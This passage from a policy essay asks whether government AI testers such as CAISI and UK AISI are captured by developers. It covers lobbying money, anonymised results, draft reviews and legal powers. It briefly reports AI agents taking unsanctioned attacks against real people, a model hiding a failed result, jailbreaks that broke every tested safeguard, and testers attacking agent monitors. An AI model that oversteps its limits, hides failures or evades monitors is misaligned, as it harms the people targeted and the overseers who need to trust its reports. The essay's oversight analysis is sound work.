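Campaign money could still give legislators a reason to please developers. Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Stan, they spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, nearly all of it from two rival networks.

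Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. It has substantial backing from Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

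Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Their combined spending was more than twice CAISI's annual budget. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

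This split is a problem for the iron-triangle model. The contractors Adams studied competed for the same orders, but they didn't fund candidates who wanted tighter control of contractors. When developers and their investors back opposing sides, a legislator can't please the whole industry, and each camp has a reason to expose favours done for the other.

The division is easy to overstate, though. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of late June, the two sides had fought each other in only one race in the country, the New York primary. Elsewhere each network mostly backed its own preferred candidates, many of whom were likely to win. During the primaries, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had already won theirs. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why such records mean little. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in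 which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Money spent on a safe seat can't change the result, but it may buy some goodwill from the winner.

The two camps could oppose each other on state laws and still both prefer a government tester that reports in private. Their campaign spending doesn't show what either camp wants from CAISI.

The spending did little to frighten politicians in 2026. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the South Carolina race that Andrews won, the most they spent on any competitive general election. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and suggested that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. That month Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

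Money given to the president may matter more than money given to legislators, because his officials can change CAISI's work without asking Congress. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a tracker that White runs, counts more than $207 million from AI industry sources to federal recipients in the 2026 election cycle and lists $42 million of it under Donald Trump. These sources include investors as well as developers, and the total doesn't show what any donor asked for. The administration's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June suggests that the money didn't buy the industry complete protection.

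### OpenAI's case for a bigger testing budget

*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two requests Altman made during a week in Washington in June 2026. He wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing AI and more scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also wanted Congress to reject proposals that would make developers get federal approval before releasing a model.

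This could be a company asking for competent testers. Incompetent ones waste its engineers' time, miss flaws that could later embarrass it, and may raise false alarms. A firm can sincerely want the government to know more about its models and still think an approval system would be slow and clumsy. Many independent people hold both views.

A more suspicious reading is that OpenAI wanted well-funded tests as a substitute for rules, which is the role Olney foresaw for the railroads' regulator. The two requests fit this reading just as well, since they would place no burden on OpenAI and would leave it free to release whatever it liked.

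OpenAI's later behaviour is evidence against the suspicious reading, at least in its simple form. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by September the company was asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluations before a model is deployed. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top executive also endorsed a bill to require outside safety reviews. A company that supported testing only to avoid rules wouldn't have voluntarily backed either.

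Whether it was voluntary is debatable. The agents' attack on Hugging Face had become public by then, and a company that expects rules anyway has good reason to help write them. Anthropic has also asked for federal rules, and Amodei repeated the request in a letter at the end of November. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", so even developers that want regulation don't agree on its form.

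Better evidence would come from a conflict between the company's interests and the tester's. If CAISI published a damaging report on an OpenAI model and OpenAI still asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget, the generous reading would look much stronger. CAISI has published no such report, so OpenAI hasn't faced that choice.

Even if the generous reading is right, CAISI's director would know which company had spoken up for the budget, and that the company could keep quiet next time.

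### Worried citizens and budget lobbyists

The public does have organisations that follow AI. On 16 September 2026, twenty of them wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The signatories included Common Cause, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Public Citizen, which Nader founded in 1971.

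Olson's theory can explain some of these groups. He thought that many lobbies were by-products of organisations that people joined for another reason. Consumer Reports fits that description because people pay it for product reviews. Other groups rely on a few large donors rather than millions of small ones. These groups already have staff, so the public is not simply unorganised.

But the signatories weren't lobbying for CAISI. Their letter doesn't mention the centre, its budget or its missing reports. They wanted a government with the power to set standards, and some of them may see a voluntary tester as an obstacle to that, so CAISI could lack defenders even among people who share its purpose.

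Money is another difficulty. Public First Action, the non-profit behind the Public First network, is one of the largest groups campaigning for AI safety. In February Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported that the group had raised nearly $50 million and hoped to reach $75 million. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million. Anthropic has said that its donations to the non-profit can't be used on elections, according to Sledge, but they can pay for other advocacy. So one of the groups best able to defend CAISI gets much of its known funding from a company that CAISI tests. It might well campaign for the release of a harsh report on an OpenAI model, but outsiders can't know whether it would do the same for a report on Claude until that happens.

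Individual citizens mostly speak up once and briefly. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments from their analysis as too short, and individuals had sent about 80% of them. Writing even a paragraph to a federal agency shows real concern, but the people who do so are unlikely to know that the House committee drafts CAISI's budget in the spring, or that the words "up to" in last year's instructions let NIST spend less than $10 million on CAISI.

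A constituency in Huntington's sense does know such things. Its lobbyists read the draft, ask a friendly legislator to change "up to" to "no less than", and check the following year that the change is still there.

CAISI has had a little help of this kind. In April, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), posted on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the leaders of the House appropriations committee and its relevant subcommittee to fully fund NIST's AI work, including CAISI. The committee's bill the next month gave NIST $4 million less than the administration had requested, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That small difference doesn't show how CAISI fared.

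A single letter shows that someone outside the industry has noticed CAISI's budget, but it does not yet show that anyone will defend it every year. The letter also predates the halt to CAISI's public reports. The fiscal 2028 budget round will be the first to begin since the halt, and outside groups will have to decide whether to ask only for CAISI's funding or for its public reports as well.

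## How capture would show in what is tested and published

A group that gets CAISI's reports released will still have to judge whether developers influenced their contents. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out a standard for such judgements. They thought people accused agencies of capture far too readily. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the Gulf oil spill of 2010, commentators on the left and the right blamed captured regulators, often on thin evidence.

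Carpenter and Moss compare proving capture to a murder inquiry. If a son quarrelled bitterly with his father a few days before the father was murdered, detectives would want to talk to the son, but the quarrel alone wouldn't convict him. Much of the evidence for capture is no stronger than that quarrel. Even Olney's letter about the railroads and their regulator, which scholars have quoted for decades, shows only what one lawyer expected to happen.

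### What an accuser would have to show

Carpenter and Moss define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that others could dispute and perhaps refute, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they should show that the industry meant to bring about the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

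The public interest in AI testing is hard to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes can serve as the measure, since Congress has passed them and the courts have upheld them, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a statute. UK AISI's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. A workable measure would be whether an official who read everything the tester wrote about a model would accurately understand its dangers. Someone who thinks testers should also help national companies compete would reject that measure.

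Finding that the industry gained isn't enough to show a shift, because almost any policy leaves somebody better off. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe a case in which inferring influence from gain misled people for years. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting, and later writers assumed that established stations had quietly arranged it to keep out rivals. Moss and a colleague found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

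The requirement that industry take some action is the hardest to apply to AI testing. A tester might soften a report because it fears losing access, even if the developer has said nothing. Under this standard, that counts as capture only if the developer had hinted at withdrawing access or had insisted on keeping the option to do so as a way to influence the tester. Carpenter and Moss accept that their rule will miss some real cases, and think false accusations are the more common mistake. In AI testing, the missed cases could be the ones that matter most, because a developer seldom has to threaten a tester that badly needs its models.

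The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator, probably comes closest to meeting it among American cases, but they have doubts about even that one.

Nothing in a tester's published work is likely to meet this standard alone, but it can still be evidence for or against capture when compared with other explanations. Other studies in the same volume suggest what those explanations are. One found that political appointees at the American mine-safety agency changed its enforcement beyond any influence the industry had. Another argued that an agency in a complicated field may seem to favour companies while honestly pursuing the public interest, because it needs information that only they have. For the AI testers, the alternatives to developer capture are control by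 the executive and the ordinary limits of a small office doing difficult work.

### Weak and strong capture

Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak when industry influence makes a public body less useful than it should be, but the public is still better off with the body than without it. It is strong when the public would do better to abolish the body or start again.

Moss and Carpenter express this as arithmetic. Let B be the benefit of a policy, K its cost and C the loss that capture causes. Assuming a policy is worth having whenever it does more good than harm, capture is strong when B − K − C is below zero. In an invented example, testing prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs $10 million. If developers' influence reduces that benefit by $30 million, the public is still $60 million better off than with no testing, and the capture is weak. If it reduces the benefit by $95 million,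 the public is $5 million worse off than with no testing, and the capture is strong.

A government tester could do more harm than good by giving false assurance. If its test of a model is a formality, a bank that trusts the result may skip its own checks and use a model that nobody has properly checked.

The strength of capture is distinct from how widely it spreads. A tester could be honest about cyberattacks, fraud and persuasion but go easy on biological weapons, and that one failure could outweigh the rest of its work. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare among American regulators and that some weak capture is common. If AI testers resemble those regulators, an observer should expect small distortions in otherwise useful work.

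### Dangers that drop out of the tests

A tester can measure accurately and still suit the industry if it stops measuring something that would embarrass developers. Outsiders would see a category of harm disappear from the list of tests, or stay on the list while the tester stopped publishing results for it.

The clearest British example is from February 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Rost reports that bias, discrimination and wider social harms fell outside its scope, and attributes the changes in its remit to politics rather than technical advice. Developers may well have been pleased, but ministers made the decision, and Rost doesn't say that any company asked them to. There is also a reasonable case for the narrower remit, since Britain already has equality and data-protection regulators, while few other public bodies could test whether a model helps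 someone make a nerve agent.

UK AISI also kept more of its social research than the new name suggests. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers political persuasion and emotional dependence, and found that over a third of British people had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. UK AISI's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes studies of voters, fraud and child sexual abuse material. No title on the list mentions bias or discrimination, so UK AISI does seem to have cut that work.

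The best-documented change of scope in the United States added to what CAISI tests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to look for foreign influence in Chinese models, and it now measures how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. The government did not need a request from developers to make this change.

When a tester drops a test would be better evidence of capture than which tests it runs. For example, if a tester dropped its test of advice on growing viruses a month after one developer's model did badly on it, and other developers' models had done well, a lack of staff would be a poor explanation.

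### Results without names

UK AISI's first published test results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024), cover five models, which it calls Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and some gave harmful answers even without one. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers couldn't tell which models these were or whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

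The five unnamed models were already on the market, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), so the institute wasn't protecting any developer's launch. The report also mentions a pre-release test of another unnamed model.

The British and American institutes named models that winter, when they jointly published evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A year later, the Trends Report mostly went back to using totals and labels instead of names. Customers would most want names in its comparison of safeguards. An expert took ten minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. Breaking those of a system released six months later took more than seven hours and a new kind of attack. UK AISI attributed such differences mainly to how much effort companies had made, so readers learned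 that some companies had neglected their safeguards but not which ones.

Because the results were published without names, coverage focused on the average. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* led with the improvement, although UK AISI had broken through the safeguards of every system it had tested. Both statements are true, but a company whose safeguards were among the weakest would much prefer the emphasis on improvement.

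UK AISI said it left the models unnamed because it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". That is partly fair, because tests done months apart on changing systems are a poor basis for ranking them. Naming the weakest model would also tell attackers which one to target. And in 2024, companies may have been unwilling to take part without anonymity. Agreeing to it would have been understandable for a new office, but also a concession to the industry. The security argument weakens with time. Hardly anyone still uses the models of early 2024, so UK AISI could identify Red today without helping attackers.

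UK AISI named more models in 2026, some of them in unflattering reports. One report covered GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. Another covered an accident in UK AISI's own laboratory, when AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed the accident and in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The accident embarrassed both UK AISI and Anthropic, so both had a motive to keep quiet, and its disclosure is among the better evidence that UK AISI doesn't hide bad results.

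Up to 26 October 2026, the titles and summaries in the list name models from OpenAI, Anthropic and three Chinese companies, but none from Google DeepMind, which appears only as a research partner. This may be because OpenAI and Anthropic had the models that most worried the testers. Google's models may also be among the unnamed systems in the larger studies. UK AISI could settle the matter by publishing a list of every model it has tested, even without the results.

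### Who sees the draft

Any careful tester would let a developer check a draft report for mistakes, and would withhold dangerous details until the developer had fixed the flaw. Giving the developer a right to delay the whole report until after a launch, or to delete a conclusion, is much harder to defend. Outsiders would rarely see a deletion, but they might notice that reports on cooperative companies kept appearing weeks after the models went on sale.

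Reports on models from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, give a benchmark for how fast government testers can publish when the developer has no say. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later. CAISI had taken five weeks to report on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. An auditor could compare these intervals with those for American models, bearing in mind that the July assessment was preliminary and based on few tests.

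The rules on drafts are still secret, and the American government has been reducing what outsiders can read. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down details of its agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link to the page gave an error message and later led to CAISI's site. This is weak evidence that the department was hiding something, because routine changes to its website could have looked the same.

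The White House's August framework has been harder to obtain. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government handed over 132 pages in September, which revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents.

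The industry may not have wanted this secrecy. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies that weren't briefed might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. The briefed companies, whose models the government most wants to test, may have felt differently.

The terms of CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have changed since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Comparing the old and new versions would show whether the developers had gained a right to review, delay or cut the centre's findings, and CAISI's correspondence would show who asked for that right.

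### When the developer's account is milder

When developers release a model, they publish safety reports, often called system cards, which sometimes describe what a government tester found. Suppose UK AISI tells a company in a private draft that its model "reliably" helped with a dangerous task. The company writes "occasionally" in its system card, and UK AISI then writes "occasionally" in its own public report. The two public documents would agree, and only someone who had seen the private draft could tell that the word had changed.

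A difference in scores is much weaker evidence, because honest testers often get different scores from the same model. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and breaks up its work. When UK AISI improved the scaffold around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. UK AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget that an ordinary one needed. A developer in a hurry or a tester with little money could therefore get a lower, more reassuring score without being dishonest. Scores will also differ if UK AISI tests a model without safeguards and the developer tests the product that customers will use.

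Comparing how the tester and the developer describe the same transcripts would avoid most of these problems. If the tester saw a model hide a failed result and the developer called it a formatting error, the score would no longer matter. UK AISI has been attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents, and it published early lessons in July 2026. Companies also describe those monitors publicly, so their claims could be compared with UK AISI's notes.

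### Releases after bad findings

UK AISI got past each system's safeguards with a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, but companies sold such models anyway. OpenAI likewise released GPT-6 Astra after UK AISI had tested it for unsanctioned attacks. Releases after bad findings are therefore common, mainly because neither testing body can stop them.

Some of these releases were probably sensible. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours may add little to what a criminal could already do, and the developer may have fixed the flaw or started watching for the attack.

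It would be more suspicious if the tester changed its standard to suit a launch. Suppose a tester rates a model as high-risk if it can guide a novice through five of the ten steps in making a virus. A new model can do six, and two weeks before its release the tester raises the threshold to seven. The tester may have a good reason, such as evidence that the easy steps were never what held novices back. But if the developer suggested the change, and the tester had applied the old threshold to a rival's model in the spring, the tester would need to explain the timing.

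A loosened threshold would be an example of what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules that apply to them. Carpenter and Moss think this is now probably more common than the capture Stigler described, in which companies shut out competitors. Corrosive capture also fits a testing body better.

No public record shows either testing body changing a threshold like this. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if one did, because UK AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret. It has good reason to, since the details might help someone cause harm.

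### Harsh words for companies that give no access

If fear of losing access shapes what testers write, they will probably be franker about companies that don't give them access. CAISI's publications seem at first to fit this pattern. Since it took that name in June 2025, it has published evaluations of Chinese models and used American ones mainly for comparison.

| Chinese model | Date of report | Main findings | How American models appear |
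|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind on performance, cost, security and adoption | By name: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, behind American leaders, heavily censored in Chinese | By name, with scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Best Chinese model so far, about eight months behind | As the frontier it trails |
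| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Well behind on cyberattacks, safeguards did not stop it | In the text, as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" |

The first report was blunt. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow planted hostile instructions. Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates". CAISI has published nothing as detailed and damning about a company with which it has a testing agreement.

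However, the president had ordered the reports on Chinese models. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, and it contains a good deal about American leadership in AI. CAISI would have published the same series even if its staff had never met anyone from OpenAI.

Open weights further complicate the comparison. CAISI doesn't need permission to test an open model, so it can publish the results without breaching confidentiality. UK AISI explains in its Trends Report that such models are also easier to misuse, because anyone can cheaply train away their refusals and switch off any monitoring. A harsh report on a Chinese open model may therefore be justified.

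CAISI's own figures allow a partial check for a slant toward American companies. Its December 2025 evaluation gives scores on eight tests for two open-weight models, China's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Kimi scored higher on seven of the eight. It also scored above Anthropic's Opus 4 on three and above GPT-5 on one. Officials who wanted only to flatter American companies would hardly have published those scores, so any slant lies more in the choice of models and the wording of the summaries than in the numbers.

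The Kimi K3 assessment contains a subtler imbalance. The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure the models' full abilities, but left Kimi's on. They then reported that Kimi's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. The method is sound for comparing ability, and the report explains it. But a reader could easily think the American safeguards had passed the same test, when they had been switched off.

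To separate the effect of access from the effects of nationality and open weights, an observer would need CAISI reports on two American open-weight models, one from a company with a testing agreement and one from a company without. OpenAI has an agreement, and Meta had none in May 2026. If the two companies' models did equally badly but CAISI wrote more gently about OpenAI's, neither nationality nor open weights could explain the difference.

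Britain offers a rougher comparison. UK AISI needs access to the same American companies' models as CAISI does, but it has published damaging findings about them by name. Dependence on access alone therefore probably doesn't explain CAISI's silence. This suggests a cause particular to CAISI, most obviously the White House, though UK AISI's larger staff also makes it easier for it to publish.

### How far a sign should move an observer

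A simple probability example, with invented numbers, shows why a selective change in a tester's reports is more informative about capture than complete silence. Suppose an observer thinks that exactly one of three explanations is true, and gives developer capture, executive control and ordinary limits a one-in-three chance each.

The observer now sees all publication stop. Under executive control, this might have a probability of, say, 0.8, because officials can stop an office from publishing with one instruction. Under capture it is less likely, say 0.5, because developers would also lose the favourable reports that benefit them. Under ordinary limits it is only 0.2, since a short-staffed office would normally still publish something. Because the three explanations started with equal chances, the updated chance of capture is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three, which is 0.5 /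 1.5, or 33%.

In another case, publication continues, but findings soften only where the developer can withdraw access. Capture would produce this pattern, so the pattern's likelihood under capture is 0.6. It is 0.2 under a White House with its own aims, which would have little reason to soften only those findings, and 0.1 under overwork, which wouldn't affect those findings in particular. If the three explanations again start out equally likely, the probability of capture is now 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67.

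| Explanation | At the start | After all publication stops | After softening only where access is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer capture | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Executive control | 33% | 53% | 22% |
| Ordinary limits | 33% | 13% | 11% |

A testing body that publishes nothing is not showing a sign of capture, because total silence leaves the chance of capture unchanged. It makes executive control a more likely explanation and ordinary limits a less likely one.

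The result also depends on the starting chances. Someone who had followed the events of 2026 might begin with 10% for capture, 60% for executive control and 30% for ordinary limits. After seeing the selective softening, they would raise capture to 29%, but executive control would still be the most likely explanation, at 57%.

The actual halt to CAISI's reports was close to the first case. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the Kimi K3 assessment had come out six weeks after officials reportedly ordered the pause. In that assessment, the only known exception, CAISI worked with a British partner and the Chinese model performed worse than American ones. Both the White House and the developers would have been content with that exception, so it does little to show whose interests the halt served. The reports that officials ordered the pause are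 better evidence than the pattern of publication, though they do not show whether anyone in the industry prompted the order.

Nobody has documented the second case at either body, and UK AISI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence against it. The example also leaves out mixed cases, such as a developer that gets the White House to silence the tester.

### The records an auditor would need

An outside auditor with access to both sides' files could replace most of these guesses with facts. The auditor would need:

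- A list of every evaluation the body has started, including those it never finished or published, with the developer's name, the exact version of the model, the state of its safeguards and whether the developer could have refused. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations are of little use to an outsider who can't see which ones led to a report.
- The test plan and thresholds as they stood before each test, with the date, author and reason for every later change. Without these, nobody can say whether a danger dropped out of the plan before or after a model did badly on it.
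- The transcripts and scores, so that a second expert could check whether the written finding matches what the model did.
- Every draft of each report, with the comments of the developer and of other government offices kept apart, so that a change that a company asked for can't pass as one that a minister wanted.
- The access agreements, old and new, along with a log of each time a developer refused a model, delivered it late or mentioned future access during a dispute over a finding.
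- Whatever the tester told other parts of government. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy. If CAISI warned government buyers about a flaw and left it out of a public report, the auditor should ask why.

Much of this is sensitive, so the auditor would need a security clearance and have to keep some of the evidence secret. The auditor could still start with a simple task, sorting the evaluations by whether the developer could have withdrawn access. Someone who didn't know which group a report was in would then compare its first draft with the final version, and the auditor would count how often the findings became milder in each group.

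## Whether legal powers would prevent capture or invite it

At present an auditor could see those records only if the tester and the developer agreed to share them, and the tester can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Many critics want the law to change both. In the September letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, the signatories argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". If the law required a developer to hand over its model, the developer couldn't threaten to withhold it.

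Opponents reply that legal powers would invite capture. Today, CAISI can at most embarrass a developer. If it could also stop a release, every developer would have a strong reason to get friendly people into the office.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different powers. Congress could give a tester the right to examine any model without giving anyone the power to keep that model off the market.

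### Access and approval

In the earlier example, a tester kept quiet about a finding worth 10 for fear of losing access worth 4 in each period, with each later period weighted at 0.9 of the one before. Now suppose a law guarantees access to the model but can't make the developer's engineers helpful, and their help accounts for 1 of the 4. Losing that help permanently would mean a loss of 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. This is less than 10, so the tester would publish even if it were certain to lose the help. A right of access can therefore remove most of the developer's leverage, even if the tester has no power to block a model.

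A regulator's power to delay releases changes what a developer has at stake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model would earn $500 million a month and a regulator might delay it for three months. If the developer would never recover those sales, the delay would cost it $1.5 billion. Lobbying that lowers the chance of a delay by two percentage points would then be worth $30 million, three times CAISI's annual budget.

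The higher stakes also give some people a reason to want a strict regulator. A rival gains when a competitor's model is delayed, and an official who approves a model that then kills people will have to explain the decision. CAISI's officials face much less of that pressure now, since nobody needs their approval to release a model.

A possible compromise is to make testing compulsory without giving the tester power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that such a rule binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. A developer would therefore no longer gain by refusing access, but it would gain by keeping CAISI's budget small. It might not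 have to do anything to achieve this, because the budget is already so small.

### Bernstein's ageing commissions

The political scientist Marver Bernstein made the best-known argument that regulators decay. His *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described a four-stage life cycle, based on the big federal commissions such as the Interstate Commerce Commission.

In the first stage, gestation, people whom an industry has harmed campaign for a law, often for twenty years or more. The law they get is usually a compromise with vague goals. In its youth, the new commission is keen but inexperienced, and the companies it faces have better lawyers. Its supporters think they have won and turn to other causes, and the president and Congress lose interest too. In maturity, the commission stops fighting the companies it deals with every day and comes to care about good relations with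 them. It relies on precedent and routine. By old age, it mainly protects the industry's existing arrangements, its budget shrinks, and only a scandal is likely to revive it.

Bernstein partly blamed the commissions' independence for their capture. Congress had kept them apart from the president to protect them from politics, but he thought this also cut them off from the one politician with enough support to back them against an industry. He wanted closer ties to the executive. CAISI already has those ties, and the White House used them in 2026 to halt its reports, so Bernstein's remedy would replace the risk of industry capture with the risk of political interference.

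Bernstein's account of a regulator's youth is the most useful part for AI. The groups now asking Congress for binding standards might celebrate a new law and move on, while the developers' lawyers kept attending every meeting about how to interpret it. But his cycle is hard to refute because it has no fixed timetable, and a regulator that is still strict may just not be old yet. He also describes how an agency changes as its outside support fades. A tester without legal powers can lose support in the same way, so denying it powers doesn't protect it from ageing.

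### Ball's private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball expects developers to influence a powerful central regulator even without corruption, because its officials will know less than the developers and will tend to defer to them. He worries at least as much about influence from groups that AI threatens. For them, the regulator would be a "legal chokepoint", a single place to press for rules against competing AI products. One of his examples, for which he cites a Nevada bill, is a rule that a licensed professional must review an AI's work. Ball thinks legislators should settle such conflicts openly rather than leave them to a supposedly technical office.

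He would divide the regulator's job among competing private bodies:

- A government commission would license them, after checking their technical competence and their independence from industry.
- A developer could choose to join one, which would set safety standards and audit the company every year.
- A certified developer would be exempt from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would still be liable if its own model escaped and caused harm.
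- The commission would review the private bodies periodically and could revoke their licences.

Ball recognises that developers might all join the most lenient body. He answers that revoking a body's licence would remove the legal protection of every company it had certified, so a careful developer wouldn't want to share a lax regulator with a careless one. To keep the bodies independent, he suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off the boards.

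This plan has an advantage over a single regulator, because a developer that captured one private body would not have captured the others. But each body would need developers as clients. Bond issuers could also choose between Moody's and Standard & Poor's, and competition didn't stop ratings from rising once issuers were paying for them.

Mass revocation also looks hard to use when so few companies build frontier models. If three of them shared a regulator and one caused a disaster, the commission would have to expose the other two to lawsuits over something they hadn't done. The companies would know that it might well hesitate. The Institute for Security and Technology prefers nearly the opposite approach to liability: developers would stay liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. It also notes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster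 and more independent than those from a new private industry.

Ball is more convincing on the limits of government. He points out that Congress has underfunded the Commerce Department office that enforces controls on chip exports, although both parties support its work. Congress could likewise give CAISI sweeping powers but too little money to use them.

### What the Atomic Energy Commission did with its powers

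The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had nearly every power that critics want for an AI tester. A 1954 law let it decide who could build and run nuclear power stations and demand whatever information it needed. The law also made it responsible for helping the industry grow.

The Atomic Energy Commission reported to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, nine senators and nine representatives who handled almost all nuclear legislation. The commission had to keep these members "fully and currently informed", which gave them a stronger right to information than Congress has over CAISI. But most of the committee's leaders wanted more reactors, so their access to information did little to expose the commission to critics.

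In 1956 a group of companies asked to build an experimental breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, about thirty miles from Detroit. The commission's panel of safety experts warned that nobody knew enough to be sure it would be safe there. The commission kept the panel's letter from the public and granted a construction permit that August. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, told Congress about the warning. Senator Clinton Anderson, who led the joint committee and generally supported nuclear power, was furious. The next year Congress made the panel permanent by law and required it to publish its reports on reactor applications. The reactor opened, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, though without harming the public.

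The commission withheld other bad news. In the mid-1960s it had scientists update an estimate of the worst possible accident. The new estimate was worse because reactors had grown, and the commission did not publish it until 1973. For years the division that developed new reactors also controlled most of the research on reactor safety. Researchers at the commission's laboratories who doubted that emergency cooling systems would work were questioning plants that their own employer was promoting. Many of their doubts came out at hearings in 1972 and 1973, when the Union of Concerned Scientists, an outside group much like Ayres and Braithwaite's third party, questioned the commission's experts.

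The commission wasn't always lenient. In 1964 its staff concluded that Bodega Head in California, close to the San Andreas Fault, was a poor place for a reactor, and the power company gave up the plan even though the safety panel had found the site acceptable. A tester without powers would have had no legal way to stop that project.

This history fits neither Bernstein nor Stigler very well. The commission didn't start out as a crusader and grow tired, and it didn't begin by serving a powerful nuclear industry, because there hardly was one. Many electricity companies were wary of reactors, so the government tried to persuade them to build by offering subsidies and, in 1957, capping their liability for an accident at $560 million. The pressure to approve reactors came at least as much from the commission's own mission as from the companies. Once the industry had grown, it had good reason to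 defend that mission.

### After the split

Congress abolished the commission in 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, and another agency took over development. The regulators got their own research office, so they no longer relied on the reactor-builders to study reactor safety. When Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977, several committees took over its work, and critics could take their concerns to more than one of them.

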